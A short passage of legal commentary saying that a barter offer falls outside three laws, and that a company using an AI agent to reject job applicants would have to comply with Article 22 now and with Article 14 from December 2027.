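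The barter offer falls outside all three laws, unless perhaps the supplier is a sole trader whom a refusal would seriously hurt. If the same company used an agent to reject job applicants, it would have to comply with Article 22 now and with Article 14 from December 2027.
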